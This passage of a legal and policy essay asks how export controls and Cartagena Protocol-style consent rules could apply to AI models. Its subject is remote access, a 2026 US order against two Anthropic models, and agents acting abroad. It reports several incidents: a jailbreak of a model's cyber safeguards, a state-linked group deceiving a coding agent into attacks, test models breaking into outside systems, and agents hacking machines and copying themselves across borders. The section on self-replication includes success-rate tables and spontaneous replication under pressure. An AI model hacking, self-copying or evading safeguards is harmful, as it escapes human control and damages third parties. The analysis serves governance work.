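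The company had also asked who exports the results of a computation. The bureau reasoned that the user benefits most from taking the results abroad, so the user, not the provider, is the main party to the export. But the rules defined an exporter as a person in the United States, so a user in another country could not be one. Unless the provider was the user's agent, the results could leave the country with no exporter. Under a consent regime with similar definitions, nobody would then be responsible for sending the notification.

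The bureau did mention one restriction on services. An American needs a licence for work that they know will directly help a missile project in certain countries, or a chemical or biological weapons project anywhere. This rule depends on what the customer is doing, so it can apply even when nothing has been exported.

In a second opinion, in January 2011, the bureau concluded that a cloud provider does not make an export when its foreign technicians can see customers' data, because the provider is not the one exporting the data. The law firm Nixon Peabody (2011) pointed out that the bureau had put the burden of compliance on the users of cloud services and had addressed only a few situations.

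The third opinion, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014), is the closest to remote use of an AI model. It concerned an online shop whose customers use programs on the shop's servers without downloading them. The bureau concluded that no software is exported when a foreign user sends data to an American server and receives the processed data back. Foreign governments could therefore use certain restricted encryption programs on a server in the United States without a licence.

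The bureau added that there might still be an export of technology, which in these rules means information needed to develop, produce or use something. This matters more for AI than it did for the programs of 2014, because an AI model can give customers information they never had, such as how to make a controlled component, while a spreadsheet just adds up their own figures. If that information is controlled technology, sending it abroad could be an export even though the model stays at home. This would apply only to answers that contain such information, so a summary of a customer's lease would remain outside the rules.

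### Exports that stay in the country

American law also treats the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States as an export, called a deemed export. The destination is the country where that person most recently became a citizen or permanent resident. A laboratory in Ohio that shows controlled chip designs to a visiting Brazilian engineer is therefore exporting them to Brazil, and it may need a licence first. A similar release in a third country, such as a German laboratory showing the designs to an Indian engineer, is a deemed reexport.

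For this purpose, a foreign person is roughly anyone who is not a US citizen, a permanent resident or a protected person such as a refugee. The rule makes sense because an engineer who has understood the designs can carry that knowledge abroad, and nobody can take it back.

People who use a model, for example to repair a program, usually learn almost nothing that would help them build the model or run it elsewhere. An employee who works on the model's training code or has access to its weights can gain that knowledge, so the rule on deemed exports fits that employee fairly well. To apply the rule to ordinary customers, a government has to argue that using a model releases the technology inside it.

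### The order of 12 June 2026

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of partners for defensive security work. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that researchers at Amazon found a way around Fable's safeguards. Their prompts led the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit a flaw. The US government learned of the researchers' report.

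At 5.21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received the Commerce Department's letter requiring a licence to export the two models. The order, signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, applied to any foreign person, wherever located. According to The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, it expressly included deemed exports and threatened criminal and civil penalties. It therefore covered a French citizen using Fable in Boston and Anthropic's foreign employees as fully as a user in Shanghai.

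Anthropic disabled both models for everyone that night, including Americans. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), it agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but said the process should be transparent and set out in statute. It objected that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow weakness, and that the same standard would stop every developer from releasing new models.

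The government gave part of its explanation in the letter. Officials feared that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models, Reuters reported in The Straits Times' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, wrote that the administration hoped Anthropic would fix the safety problem so that the control could end, according to InfoQ (2026). More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts sided with the company in an open letter on 14 June.

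The exemption of 26 June let a list of partners and their foreign employees use Mythos 5. It also restored access for Anthropic's own foreign employees, but not for Fable's customers. Anthropic was probably more likely to release technology, in the usual legal sense, to these employees than to anyone else. Restoring their access first is therefore easier to explain as a judgement about whom the government trusted than as an application of the rule on deemed exports.

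On 30 June the Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models, and Fable returned the next day, nineteen days after the order. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens for dangerous requests. The company says the classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 per cent of the time. Lutnick also obtained commitments from Anthropic about detecting and dealing with security problems, according to a Reuters report in DW.

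The classifier treats requests from Ohio and Shanghai the same way. The government had used a law about foreigners to get the product changed for everybody, so the episode resembles a safety recall more than a border control. A receiving country with a consent regime might similarly want to make its approval depend on better safeguards, but it would need some power over the developer, which Washington had and most countries lack.

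### Whether access was an export

Mayer Brown's lawyers, writing on Mondaq, identify two legal grounds in the letter. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that lets the Commerce Department set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets the department tell a company it needs a licence because of an unacceptable risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence. Both grounds allow the department to control exports and transfers, so it still has to show that letting someone use a model counts as an export or transfer.

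The lawyers doubt that it is. The three opinions on cloud computing were still on the bureau's website when the letter went out, and companies had relied on them for years. The pending Remote Access Security Act also suggests that the bureau needed a new statute. The letter treated the models as technology without identifying a product that they were needed to develop, produce or use. The word "models" has been in the regulations' definition of technology since at least 1996 and plainly did not refer to AI models of this kind.

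The second ground also seems too narrow for such a broad order. The regulation on military intelligence is limited to particular countries, including China and Russia, while the letter covered every foreign person in the world. The lawyers know of no precedent for this, but they accept that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the government some factual basis for its concern.

One practical defense of the order's breadth is that a ban limited to Chinese and Russian citizens would be easy to evade. A Chinese intelligence officer could open an account through a company in Malaysia or recruit somebody with a Canadian passport. But the officer could also use an American front company, which the order did not cover, and might not have needed Fable. Anthropic reports that every model it tested, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot, could produce the same demonstration of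 the flaw. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, although other researchers with the Amazon report could check it.

Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, argues that export controls fit remote use badly because they assume a controlled item moves from one jurisdiction to another. If access counts as a deemed export, the transfer can take place even when the model and the user are both in the United States. Reddie thinks governments are moving from controlling AI models to controlling who may use them and for what, which turns developers into gatekeepers. On this view, the government can restrict remote use even when nothing crosses a border, so the definition of a crossing matters much less.

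A lawsuit over the order might have settled whether access is an export. Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, had built its platform on Fable 5. It challenged the order in federal court in Washington, D.C., on 23 June, according to The Next Web (2026). MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reports Legion's claim that the order went beyond the Export Control Reform Act, among other laws. Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, so the court did not rule on whether the order was lawful. In Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), one of Legion's lawyers complains that a federal agency can still shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process".

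Countries that had come to rely on the models had no say either. Woodward and Rogoyski write that businesses and government users in allied states lost access without warning or any contractual remedy, and that the French president warned that Europe could not build on models that might be switched off overnight. A Cartagena-style rule would not have helped them, because it lets a country refuse what another country is willing to send but gives it no right to keep receiving it.

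### Sorting users by nationality

Anthropic shut out Americans too because it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. A company that provides a model over the internet normally knows a customer's email address, payment details and internet address. The internet address usually shows which country the customer is connecting from, unless the customer has disguised it, but none of these details shows citizenship. A Canadian engineer living in Chicago may have an American bank card and internet address, and an American student in Nairobi may have neither.

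The people using a model through a business account are harder still to locate. A company's software typically identifies itself with a key, a long password that all its employees may use without seeing it. If Legion's staff in Canada used the company's platform, Anthropic might see only requests from an American customer. The company might also have its own customers, unknown to Anthropic. Some requests come from programs that run overnight, when no particular person is using the model.

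Asking everyone for a passport would not have solved the problem quickly. Anthropic described Fable as deployed to hundreds of millions of people. If checking each passport took two minutes, checking 100 million would take about 3.3 million hours, or a month's work for 20,000 people. Software can read passports much faster, but a passport may not show whether its holder is a foreign person under the export rules. A permanent resident of the United States can hold a Kenyan passport without being a foreign person, and many Americans have no passport.

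Employers have long applied the rule on deemed exports because they deal with far fewer people and usually have their documents already. An engineering firm can check 300 employees before giving them access to controlled designs. The exemption of 26 June similarly listed the partner organisations that could use Mythos 5 and let them admit their own staff. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises companies to consider whether they need internal controls to establish their users' nationality. Such controls may be workable for a bank's employees, but much less so for the general public.

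Some controls on remote use are still possible despite these difficulties. A country that wanted to keep out a hazardous model would mainly care about people in its territory, whatever their citizenship. Developers can block connections from a particular country fairly quickly. In 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks while it made changes. Some Italians got around the block by connecting through other countries, but OpenAI could comply without switching off the service elsewhere.

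A consent regime could therefore have developers notify a country before opening a service to its residents. The country would approve the service once, as a host state would approve a standing deployment, and nobody would have to report individual questions. This would meet the objection that an exchange of text is too slight and too frequent to count as an entry. It would also give State C a say in the earlier example. However, developers might have to deal with nearly 200 authorities, and they might not offer the service in small countries where approval was slow or expensive to obtain.

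### The Remote Access Security Act

The bill that Mayer Brown mentions would make remote use a separate legal category, so officials would not have to call it an export. The House of Representatives passed it by 369 to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). The bill mainly responds to Chinese companies' use of American chips in foreign data centres. The Bureau of Industry and Security has since restricted that use under its existing powers.

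The US House's text of the *Remote Access Security Act* defines remote access as a foreign person using a network connection to access an item under US jurisdiction from somewhere other than where the item is. The access must be purposeful, knowing, reckless or negligent, and the Commerce Secretary must have determined that using the item could pose a serious risk to American national security or foreign policy. The Commerce Department could then require a licence for such access and penalise people who provided it unlawfully.

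The definition does not mention a border. It could cover a Kenyan citizen in Nairobi who uses a model in Virginia, and also a Kenyan citizen in Ohio who uses the same model, since Ohio is "a location other than where the item is physically located". It would not cover an American in Nairobi. The bill would remove much of the doubt about whether the government can regulate access, but developers would still have to establish users' nationality.

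An item in these rules can be equipment, software or technology, which covers chips and probably a closed model's weights. The bill from the previous U.S. Congress covered only items on the Commerce Control List, and it gave the training of certain AI models as an example of a risky use. The entry for closed weights came off that list in November 2026, so the older wording would probably no longer cover them. The newer wording might, if the Commerce Secretary made the necessary finding about risk.

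The bill has moved slowly in the Senate. In mid-November it had still not passed there, according to Mint. PolicySoup's *Remote Access Security Act* records that it went to the Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs. Four senators from both parties have introduced a companion bill. In *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, Lawler, who sponsored the bill in the House, also proposed adding its text to a larger bill.

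Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders agreed in early December to attach three other chip bills to the annual defence bill. One of them, the AI Overwatch Act, includes provisions from the White House on Chinese access to American chips in foreign data centres, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). Congress might therefore act on the problem that prompted the Remote Access Security Act without settling whether using a model from abroad should need a licence.

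### An agent that acts on machines abroad

In all these cases, a person uses a model located in another country. An AI agent can also access machines in another country without being copied there. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on an Australian portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The notification came after a delay.

Suppose the agent was running in a data centre in the United States. Its model would write a command, such as a request for a page, and a program would send it over the internet to the Australian portal. The portal would send back the page, the program would add its text to the model's input, and the model would write the next command. If the agent sent 1,000 commands of 500 bytes each, half a megabyte would have entered Australia. A 140-gigabyte file of weights is 280,000 times as large as that. Most of the information would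 have travelled the other way, from the portal to the United States.

A regime triggered by the movement of a model would not have applied to this case. No whole or partial copy arrived in Australia, and nobody there became able to run a model they could not run before. The Cartagena Protocol's duty to warn of unintentional movements would not help either, because the agent could open the files without leaving its data centre.

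Refusing to admit the model would not have made Australia safer. Even if OpenAI had kept the weights out of every Australian data centre and blocked every Australian customer, an agent in the United States could still have reached the portal. Requiring consent to a service would fail for the same reason as requiring consent to a copy. Both requirements protect a country from models run in its data centres or used by its residents, but the agent needed only a connection to a machine in Australia.

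Extending the regime by treating each command as a movement of the AI system would be impractical, because no government could review the commands in advance. An agent looking for a cheap hotel may contact websites in a dozen countries within a minute. Most of these visits are also harmless, because the websites' owners want people to visit. A better rule would distinguish between pages that are open to the public and files that are not. Laws against computer intrusion commonly make this distinction based on whether the person responsible for the machine allowed the access. This permission differs from a government's consent to an import because it comes from the machine's operator and covers a particular use.

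Someone may also direct an agent at foreign machines. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used its coding agent to attack about 30 organisations. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the group persuaded the model that the work was defensive security testing and had it do an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. A small number of the intrusions succeeded. The attackers, the machines running the model and the victims could all have been in different countries. Requiring foreign users to hold a licence might have made the attack harder, since the group had to use the model from somewhere. Requiring the victims' countries to consent before the model arrived would not have affected the attack, because no copy of the model moved.

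A rule about foreign users would do nothing if the developer itself were running the agent. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that regulators pay too much attention to the terms on which developers release models and too little to how developers deploy them. They cite OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face's systems during an internal test in July 2026. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards for the test and believed it had isolated them from outside systems. A consent procedure that begins when a model goes abroad or becomes available to customers would start too late for such a test.

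The Protocol's duty to give notice is probably its most useful part here, if it is separated from the requirement of movement. A treaty could require a developer that discovers its agent in a non-public system abroad to tell the system's operator and the national authority within a fixed time. Similarly, the GDPR normally gives an organisation 72 hours after becoming aware of a personal data breach to notify its regulator. The developer's notice could identify the agent's model, the files it opened, the times of access and a person to contact. In the Medicare case, a prompt warning could have let the portal's operator fix the weakness and check whether anyone else had used it.

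Such a rule would not prevent the first intrusion, and the time limit would mean little if the developer took weeks to notice it. A treaty would also have to require developers to keep records of their agents' actions and check them. Tracking an agent is easier than tracking an escaped mosquito, because the developer can record every command that passes through its own system. The developer can also stop the agent by shutting down machines that the developer controls, but it would lose much of that control if the agent used a foreign machine to start another copy of itself.

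## Copies that nobody sent

When an agent starts a working copy of itself on a foreign machine, a model has entered the country, and a Cartagena-style rule would cover that entry. But the rule also depends on a sender who can ask for consent, and there may not be one. In May 2026 Palisade Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, reported that an agent had copied itself across three borders in under three hours.

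### From Canada to India in 161 minutes

In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) set up four machines, in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. On the Canadian machine they started an agent built on Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. With one prompt, they instructed it to break into another machine, install a full copy of itself there and pass on the same instructions.

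The agent broke into the American machine and installed its weights and supporting software. The new copy then did the same in Finland, and the Finnish copy did it in India. The chain took 2 hours 41 minutes, about 54 minutes per border, without human help after the prompt. The researchers stopped the experiment there, although the copy in India was working and could have continued. The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* reports that the agent started in the United States and went to Canada next, but the paper's list of machines puts Canada first.

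Most of the other tests took place on a single server, divided so that one part behaved like a separate machine. A run counted as a success if the new copy answered requests. The paper's headline rates exclude runs in which the model refused the task.

| Model | Runs | Refusals | Working copies | Success rate without refusals | Success rate in all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 26 | 1 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
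| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 31 | 0 | 4 | 13% | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 59 | 11 | 16 | 33% | 27% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 124 | 77 | 9 | 19% | 7% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 36 | 0 | 2 | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 43 | 6 | 6 | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40 | 4 | 29 | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5 | 50 | 3 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 127 | 42 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 82 | 46 | 12 | 33% | 15% |

The Claude and GPT models are closed and could not reach their own weights, so they installed the weights of Qwen3.5-122B-A10B instead. Their results therefore don't measure self-copying in the strict sense.

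A chain of copies is harder to complete than a single copy. If Qwen3.6-27B succeeded a third of the time at each of three hops, about one chain in 27 would reach the end. This estimate is rough because the researchers measured the rate on one target. With the larger Qwen model, the success rate fell from 19 per cent at the first hop to 9 per cent at the second and 6 per cent at the third, again excluding refusals.

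The targets were also much easier than most real ones. The researchers had planted one simple weakness in each and left out the defences that companies normally use. The prompt named the target, and on each machine that name led to the next one in the chain. An agent outside the laboratory would have to find a reachable, vulnerable machine with chips able to run the model. Air and colleagues think this search is probably the main obstacle to self-copying in the wild. Watkins, an expert quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, adds that copying a full language model is nothing like copying a small worm, and considers it infeasible for a model as powerful as Mythos.

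### Copying without a break-in, and copying to a television

Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai had earlier tested self-copying without any break-in. They gave two open-weight models, one from Meta and one from Alibaba, the software tools to copy themselves and told them to do it. In ten trials, Meta's model produced a working copy 50 per cent of the time and Alibaba's 90 per cent, according to BGR's *AI can now replicate itself*, which notes that the paper was unreviewed. Air and colleagues report that in a later Fudan study, a smaller Alibaba model with 32 billion weights succeeded 70 per cent of the time when it had direct access to the target.

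Leaving out the break-in only partly simplifies the task, because installing the copy is also difficult. In the Palisade tests, Claude Opus 4.5 gained full control of the target in all 37 runs that it didn't refuse, but installed a working copy in only six of them.

In a post on 12 October 2026, Anthropic described tests of whether small models could spread across much cheaper machines, internet-connected devices such as smart ovens and Android television boxes. Models with up to 30 billion weights could perform many of the steps but struggled to complete the whole sequence, according to The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres*. The Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed it in tests that Anthropic had simplified by removing some security steps. The experiments did not show replication through commercial data centres, according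 to The Korea Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns* (2026). Anthropic projected that small models could reach the necessary ability by the end of 2026.

A model with nine billion weights could run on eight of the nine types of hardware Anthropic tried, according to Digital Trends' *Anthropic warns of imminent self-replicating AI*. In another test, each generation of copies could read notes left by earlier ones, and the success rate rose from 45 to 84 per cent by the fifth generation. Anthropic expected a population of such copies to double about once a day at first.

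Some security experts thought Anthropic was exaggerating. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said in Global News' *Rogue AI models could self-replicate in your smart ovens or TVs* (2026) that running a small model on cheap televisions was not a security crisis. In Engadget's *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, Michael Bailey of Georgia Tech, who has studied internet worms since the early 2000s, pointed out that the network was emulated and the break-in trivial. Others disagreed mainly about timing. Chris Canal, whose company evaluates AI models, told Engadget he would have expected to start worrying the following summer. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, said in Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026) that the likelihood was unknown, "not zero, but nor is it guaranteed".

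The critics make a good case against planning around Anthropic's date. But few of them say self-copying is impossible, and a treaty takes years to negotiate, so its drafters would need some way to address self-copying even if the date is wrong by several years.

Bailey's other objection, which is more important for the law, is that "self-replicating" is something of a misnomer, partly because Anthropic's system split a model across devices. If 40 television boxes in a dozen countries each hold a piece, no country has a complete model. Counting linked machines as one installation, as suggested earlier for volunteers' networks, would still work as a definition. But that rule also relied on the person who set up the network to notify each state. Here the owners of the boxes wouldn't know they were part of a network, and there might be nobody else who could notify the states.

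### The Cartagena definitions, hop by hop

The Cartagena Protocol covers only organisms, so the Palisade chain was not legally a transboundary movement. But if "AI model" replaced "living modified organism" throughout the Protocol, its definitions would apply differently to each of the three hops.

Finland, India and the EU are Parties to the Cartagena Protocol, according to the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety Ratification List* (2026). Canada and the United States are not on the list. Canada signed the Protocol in April 2001 but is still only a signatory, according to AMPEID's *Canada*.

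The hop from Canada to the United States was therefore between two non-Parties. The Protocol would not cover it, because even the wider definition of transboundary movement that applies to Articles 17 and 24 requires a Party at one end.

The agent's move from the United States to Finland fits only the wider definition. The advance informed agreement procedure would not apply, so the Protocol would not require anyone to ask for Finland's consent. Under Article 24, movements between Parties and non-Parties must be "consistent with the objective" of the Protocol, but it sets no procedure for notice or consent. Article 17 requires a warning only from Parties, so the Protocol would not have obliged American officials to tell anyone even if they had seen the agent leave for Finland.

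Only the hop from Finland to India was between two Parties. If it was intentional, India should have received notice and agreed beforehand. If it was unintentional, Finland would have to warn India once it knew, but only if significant harm was likely. A harmless test copy on the researchers' own machine would probably not meet that condition. The Decoder gives the countries in a different order, but the results would be the same because only the two non-Parties are swapped.

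So one agent, acting on one prompt, crossed three borders in an afternoon, and at most one of the crossings would have required consent. Someone who wanted to avoid the rule could send every copy directly from a machine in the United States. This gap also exists for seed, but a seed company usually has a reason to be where it is, such as its farms or customers. An agent can start from any suitable machine for rent.

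In 2016, the Parties adopted a definition of unintentional movement in the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Unintentional transboundary movements and emergency measures (Article 17)* (2016). It covers an organism that has "inadvertently crossed the national borders of a Party" where it "was released". Applied literally, this definition doesn't fit a chain of copies well. The researchers released the agent in Canada, and it reached Finland by itself, so one could argue that its next crossing, out of Finland, wasn't from the Party where it was released. A sensible authority would treat the start of a new copy in Finland as a new release there. Article 17 allows this reading because it refers to any occurrence under a Party's jurisdiction that results in a release. An AI treaty should state this rule explicitly, because otherwise the duty to warn might end at the first border.

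### Whether one prompt makes every crossing intentional

In the Palisade experiment, the crossing into India was fairly clearly intentional, even though no person sent the file. The researchers chose the four countries, put the machines in order and told the agent to pass on the instructions, and they wanted a copy to reach India. The chain had a good chance of failing, but people can intend results that they think are unlikely.

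They also seem to have "arranged" the crossing in the ordinary sense. A person who sets up a standing order at a bank arranges every later payment, although the bank's computer makes them. The prompt worked similarly. But a bank customer names the recipient and can cancel the order, whereas an agent might choose its own targets and the person who wrote the prompt might be unable to stop the copies.

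Suppose a criminal tells an agent to spread to as many machines as it can, and a copy reaches India. The criminal wanted copies to cross borders but may never have thought about India, and the consent procedure's reference to "the Party of import" suggests a particular country. A court could still reasonably hold that someone who wants copies everywhere wants them in India too. That ruling would help with punishing the criminal afterwards, but it would do little to secure consent beforehand, because such a criminal is unlikely to ask nearly 200 governments for permission.

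The hardest case is one in which the user never asked for copies. A company might tell an agent to keep a web service running, and the agent might copy itself abroad because it was about to lose its machine. Air and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Zhang and colleagues in which more than half of the models tested tried to replicate under operational pressure when they had access to a cluster of computers. They also report that Britain's AI Security Institute had seen no spontaneous attempts in its own evaluations. The behaviour therefore seems to depend heavily on the situation, and the company might not have expected it. In that case it would be wrong to call the crossing intentional, although the company may have been careless.

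Article 3 defines an export as an "intentional" movement without specifying whose intention counts. It seems better to count only the intentions of people and organisations, not those of the agent. An exporter has to be a natural or legal person, so if an agent's goals could make a movement intentional, consent would be necessary but nobody would have the duty to request it. A copy that no person or organisation meant to send would then be an unintentional movement, and the duty to warn would apply, much as it may for a mosquito carrying a gene drive.

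### Four possible exporters

Suppose the hop from Finland to India had happened without the researchers' preparations, and India wants to know who should have notified it. The exporter could be the person who gave the prompt, the model's developer, the publisher of the weights, or the owner of the Finnish machine that the copy came from.

The person who gave the prompt comes closest to having arranged the movement, and is the only one of the four who could have asked for consent beforehand. Palisade could easily have asked, since it knew the route in advance. However, the Protocol would require the exporter for this hop to be under Finland's jurisdiction, and Palisade, an American organisation that started its agent in Canada, might not be. The EU regulation's test, the power to send the organism, would identify Palisade more easily. But that test would fit less well as the chain grew longer,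 if the person who wrote the prompt could no longer control where copies went.

A developer can intervene more easily if its model is closed. When Claude Opus 4.6 installed copies of Qwen, Anthropic's servers computed each command, so Anthropic could in principle have refused the request or closed the account. Alibaba could do neither for the copies of Qwen3.6-27B that ran on other people's machines. It also would not know when or where a copy was about to move, so it could not notify the right country.

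Alibaba also published the weights, but the developer and publisher can be different, for instance when somebody uploads an adapted version of a model. The publisher becomes more important when the agent does not copy its own files. Air and colleagues found that in a minority of successful runs the agent downloaded the weights from Hugging Face instead, although nobody had suggested it. If an agent in Finland started a copy on a machine in India this way, the weights might come from a server in the United States, or from one in India without crossing a border. The publisher made the download possible, but it played the same part in millions of ordinary downloads. In most successful runs the weights came from the previous machine, so the publisher had no part in the movement itself.

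The owner of the Finnish machine best satisfies the jurisdiction requirement, because the file leaves from that machine and Finland can give its owner orders. But the owner is a victim of the break-in and did not arrange the transfer, so they meet the rest of the definition less well than anyone else involved. A rule that treated victims as exporters would also encourage them to keep quiet about break-ins.

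Only the person who gave the prompt could plausibly count as an exporter for prior consent, and only if that person meant copies to go abroad. The others could still have duties suited to what they can do. A closed model's developer can watch for attempts to copy models onto other people's machines, and a publisher can test a model before releasing it. The machine's owner can report a break-in, although this is more realistic for a cloud company than for the owner of a television box.

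### A clock that never starts

The Protocol's 270 days are more than 2,400 times as long as the whole Palisade chain took. At 54 minutes a hop, a single line of copies could make about 7,200 hops in 270 days. If the population doubled daily, as Anthropic expects it would at first, one copy would become more than a billion after 30 days, though the copies would run short of suitable devices long before then.

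Speeding up the review would not solve the problem, even though these comparisons make the deadline look far too slow. The period never begins if nobody sends a notification, so a deadline of 270 seconds would fail too. The rule that silence is not consent doesn't help either, because a running agent waits for an answer only if somebody has built that requirement into it.

The period still makes sense for a planned experiment like Palisade's. The researchers could have told Finland and India their plans and withheld the prompt until both agreed. They might have found nine months frustrating, but nothing would have crossed a border in the meantime. Under the EU's regulation, an exporter in Finland whose notification went unanswered would also have to send India a reminder and allow another 60 days. A shorter procedure, similar to the Protocol's exemption for contained use, would probably be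 enough for tests on machines that the researchers control.

### Installing somebody else's weights

When Claude Opus 4.6 installed Qwen's weights on a new machine, Claude's weights stayed with Anthropic. If the new machine had been in India, only Qwen would have entered the country under a rule based on weights.

That seems right for most purposes. The copy in India would have Qwen's abilities, which were much weaker than Claude's in Palisade's tests. India would learn little about what had arrived from a risk assessment of Claude, so it would need one of Qwen. Anthropic could shut down Claude's part in the operation by closing an account, but the Qwen copy would keep running. Claude would have acted in India much as the OpenAI agent acted on the Medicare portal, except that Claude would have left a working model behind.

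Along with its weights, a new copy receives instructions and supporting software, and it may also receive notes. If a rule identified a system by its weights alone, the fifth generation in Anthropic's test would count as the same system as the first, even though it was nearly twice as likely to succeed with the help of earlier notes.

This also shows a weakness in the earlier test of whether a transfer lets people run a model they could not run before. Anyone in India could already download Qwen3.6-27B, so by that test the copy from Finland changed nothing. If India had approved Qwen for general use, that approval might even have covered the copy as a later import of the same model. But India would object to an instance with instructions to break into computers. Consent to an open-weight model should therefore not extend to copies that run without the machine operator's permission. With that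 condition, the unauthorised copy would be unlawful whichever model had installed it, so India wouldn't have to decide whether Claude had crossed the border in some deeper sense.

### Duties that work without a sender

The Protocol already has some duties that do not depend on an exporter. Under Article 16, each Party must take appropriate measures to prevent unintentional movements, for example by requiring a risk assessment before an organism's first release. The Convention on Biological Diversity's *Unintentional transboundary movements of living modified organisms (Article 17)*, from the Parties' sixth meeting, urges governments to maintain such measures and to set up a mechanism for emergencies.

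For AI, this would mean that the state where a developer works requires a test of self-copying before the model's release, whether or not anyone plans to send it abroad. Under Article 16, Parties should also try to ensure that an organism has been observed for a period suited to its generation time. This idea transfers well to AI. A generation in the Palisade chain took less than an hour, so evaluators could observe ten generations in a working day. They would need to observe more than one, because a test of only the first copy would have missed the improvement that Anthropic found by the fifth.

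Developers, however, have loosened their own rules on autonomous replication. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which requires stronger safeguards for models with dangerous abilities, once listed autonomous replication as a trigger. Air and colleagues report that the 2026 version dropped it from the thresholds for those safeguards. OpenAI moved the ability to a research category, so it no longer holds up a release. Prevention at source would therefore probably need a legal requirement.

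Even then, the safeguards in an open-weight model are weak. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B refused in most runs on the first target, but its refusals varied with the wording of the request, and further training can remove them. A state could also try to make machines harder to break into, which would protect against copies from every source, including non-Parties and people who ignore the law. Some machines, such as old television boxes, would still be left unsecured.

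A state can give notice after a crossing once it knows about it, even if nobody intended the crossing. Once Finland knew that a copy had started on a Finnish machine and might have moved on, it would have to warn the states that might be affected. The Convention on Biological Diversity's text of Article 17 lists what the warning should include, where available: the estimated quantity and traits of the organism, the date and circumstances of the release, possible harm, ways to manage the risk and a person to contact. For a model, the equivalent would be the number of known copies, the weights and instructions they use, when and where they started, what they have done and how to stop them. India could use this information to look for the copy and warn the next country.

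Such a chain of warnings works only if someone is there to receive them. Article 17 requires each Party to name a contact point, but some had not, and the Parties had to urge them to do so. The Biosafety Clearing-House's *What has been done on Unintentional Transboundary Movements and Emergency Measures* reports that at a later meeting the Parties acknowledged that some countries lacked the working biosafety systems needed to carry out the article. An AI treaty would have the same difficulty and less time to respond. It should also at least invite states that have not joined to send and receive warnings, since otherwise there would be no warning about the American copy.

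Cleaning up is more complicated. Article 25 of the Convention on Biological Diversity's Cartagena Protocol lets a country affected by an illegal movement ask the Party of origin to take back or destroy the organism at its own expense. A movement is illegal if it breaks the national rules that implement the Protocol, so this could cover a criminal's copy but perhaps not an accidental one. For a model, only destruction would help. India would normally have to delete the copy, because the machine is on its territory, and could then ask Finland to pay. Finland might fairly reply that it was a victim too, and that the person who started the chain was in Canada. With a shared emergency fund, the countries would not have to argue about who should pay while the copies were still running.

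All of these measures except prevention start only when somebody notices a copy. Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days for companies to detect an intrusion. In that time, a single line of copies moving at the speed of the Palisade chain could make nearly 270 further hops.

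## Whether anyone can tell where a copy is

A company that finds a copy on its own machine after ten days may know only about that copy. A state enforcing a border rule would also need to know which country the copy came from and where else it had gone, and might have to convince another government of both. Most of the available evidence shows the location of things like an internet connection or a computer chip, not of the model itself.

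### Addresses, logs and signed reports

Regional registries assign blocks of internet addresses to companies, and commercial databases estimate where each block is in use. If a copy reaches India from an address belonging to a Finnish hosting company, the sending machine is probably in Finland. But a company may register its addresses at its head office and use them in another country. A sender can also route the copy through a rented machine elsewhere, so that the recipient in India sees only that machine's address.

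A cloud provider's internal records are better evidence of a copy's location than the region a customer selected, because the provider knows which building each server is in. Ansari finds that 15 of the 20 mechanisms mentioned earlier use technology that is already in commercial use. They are reliable only if the company deploying the model cooperates and its users have no more than moderate skill. The ratings also don't cover models that people run on their own computers.

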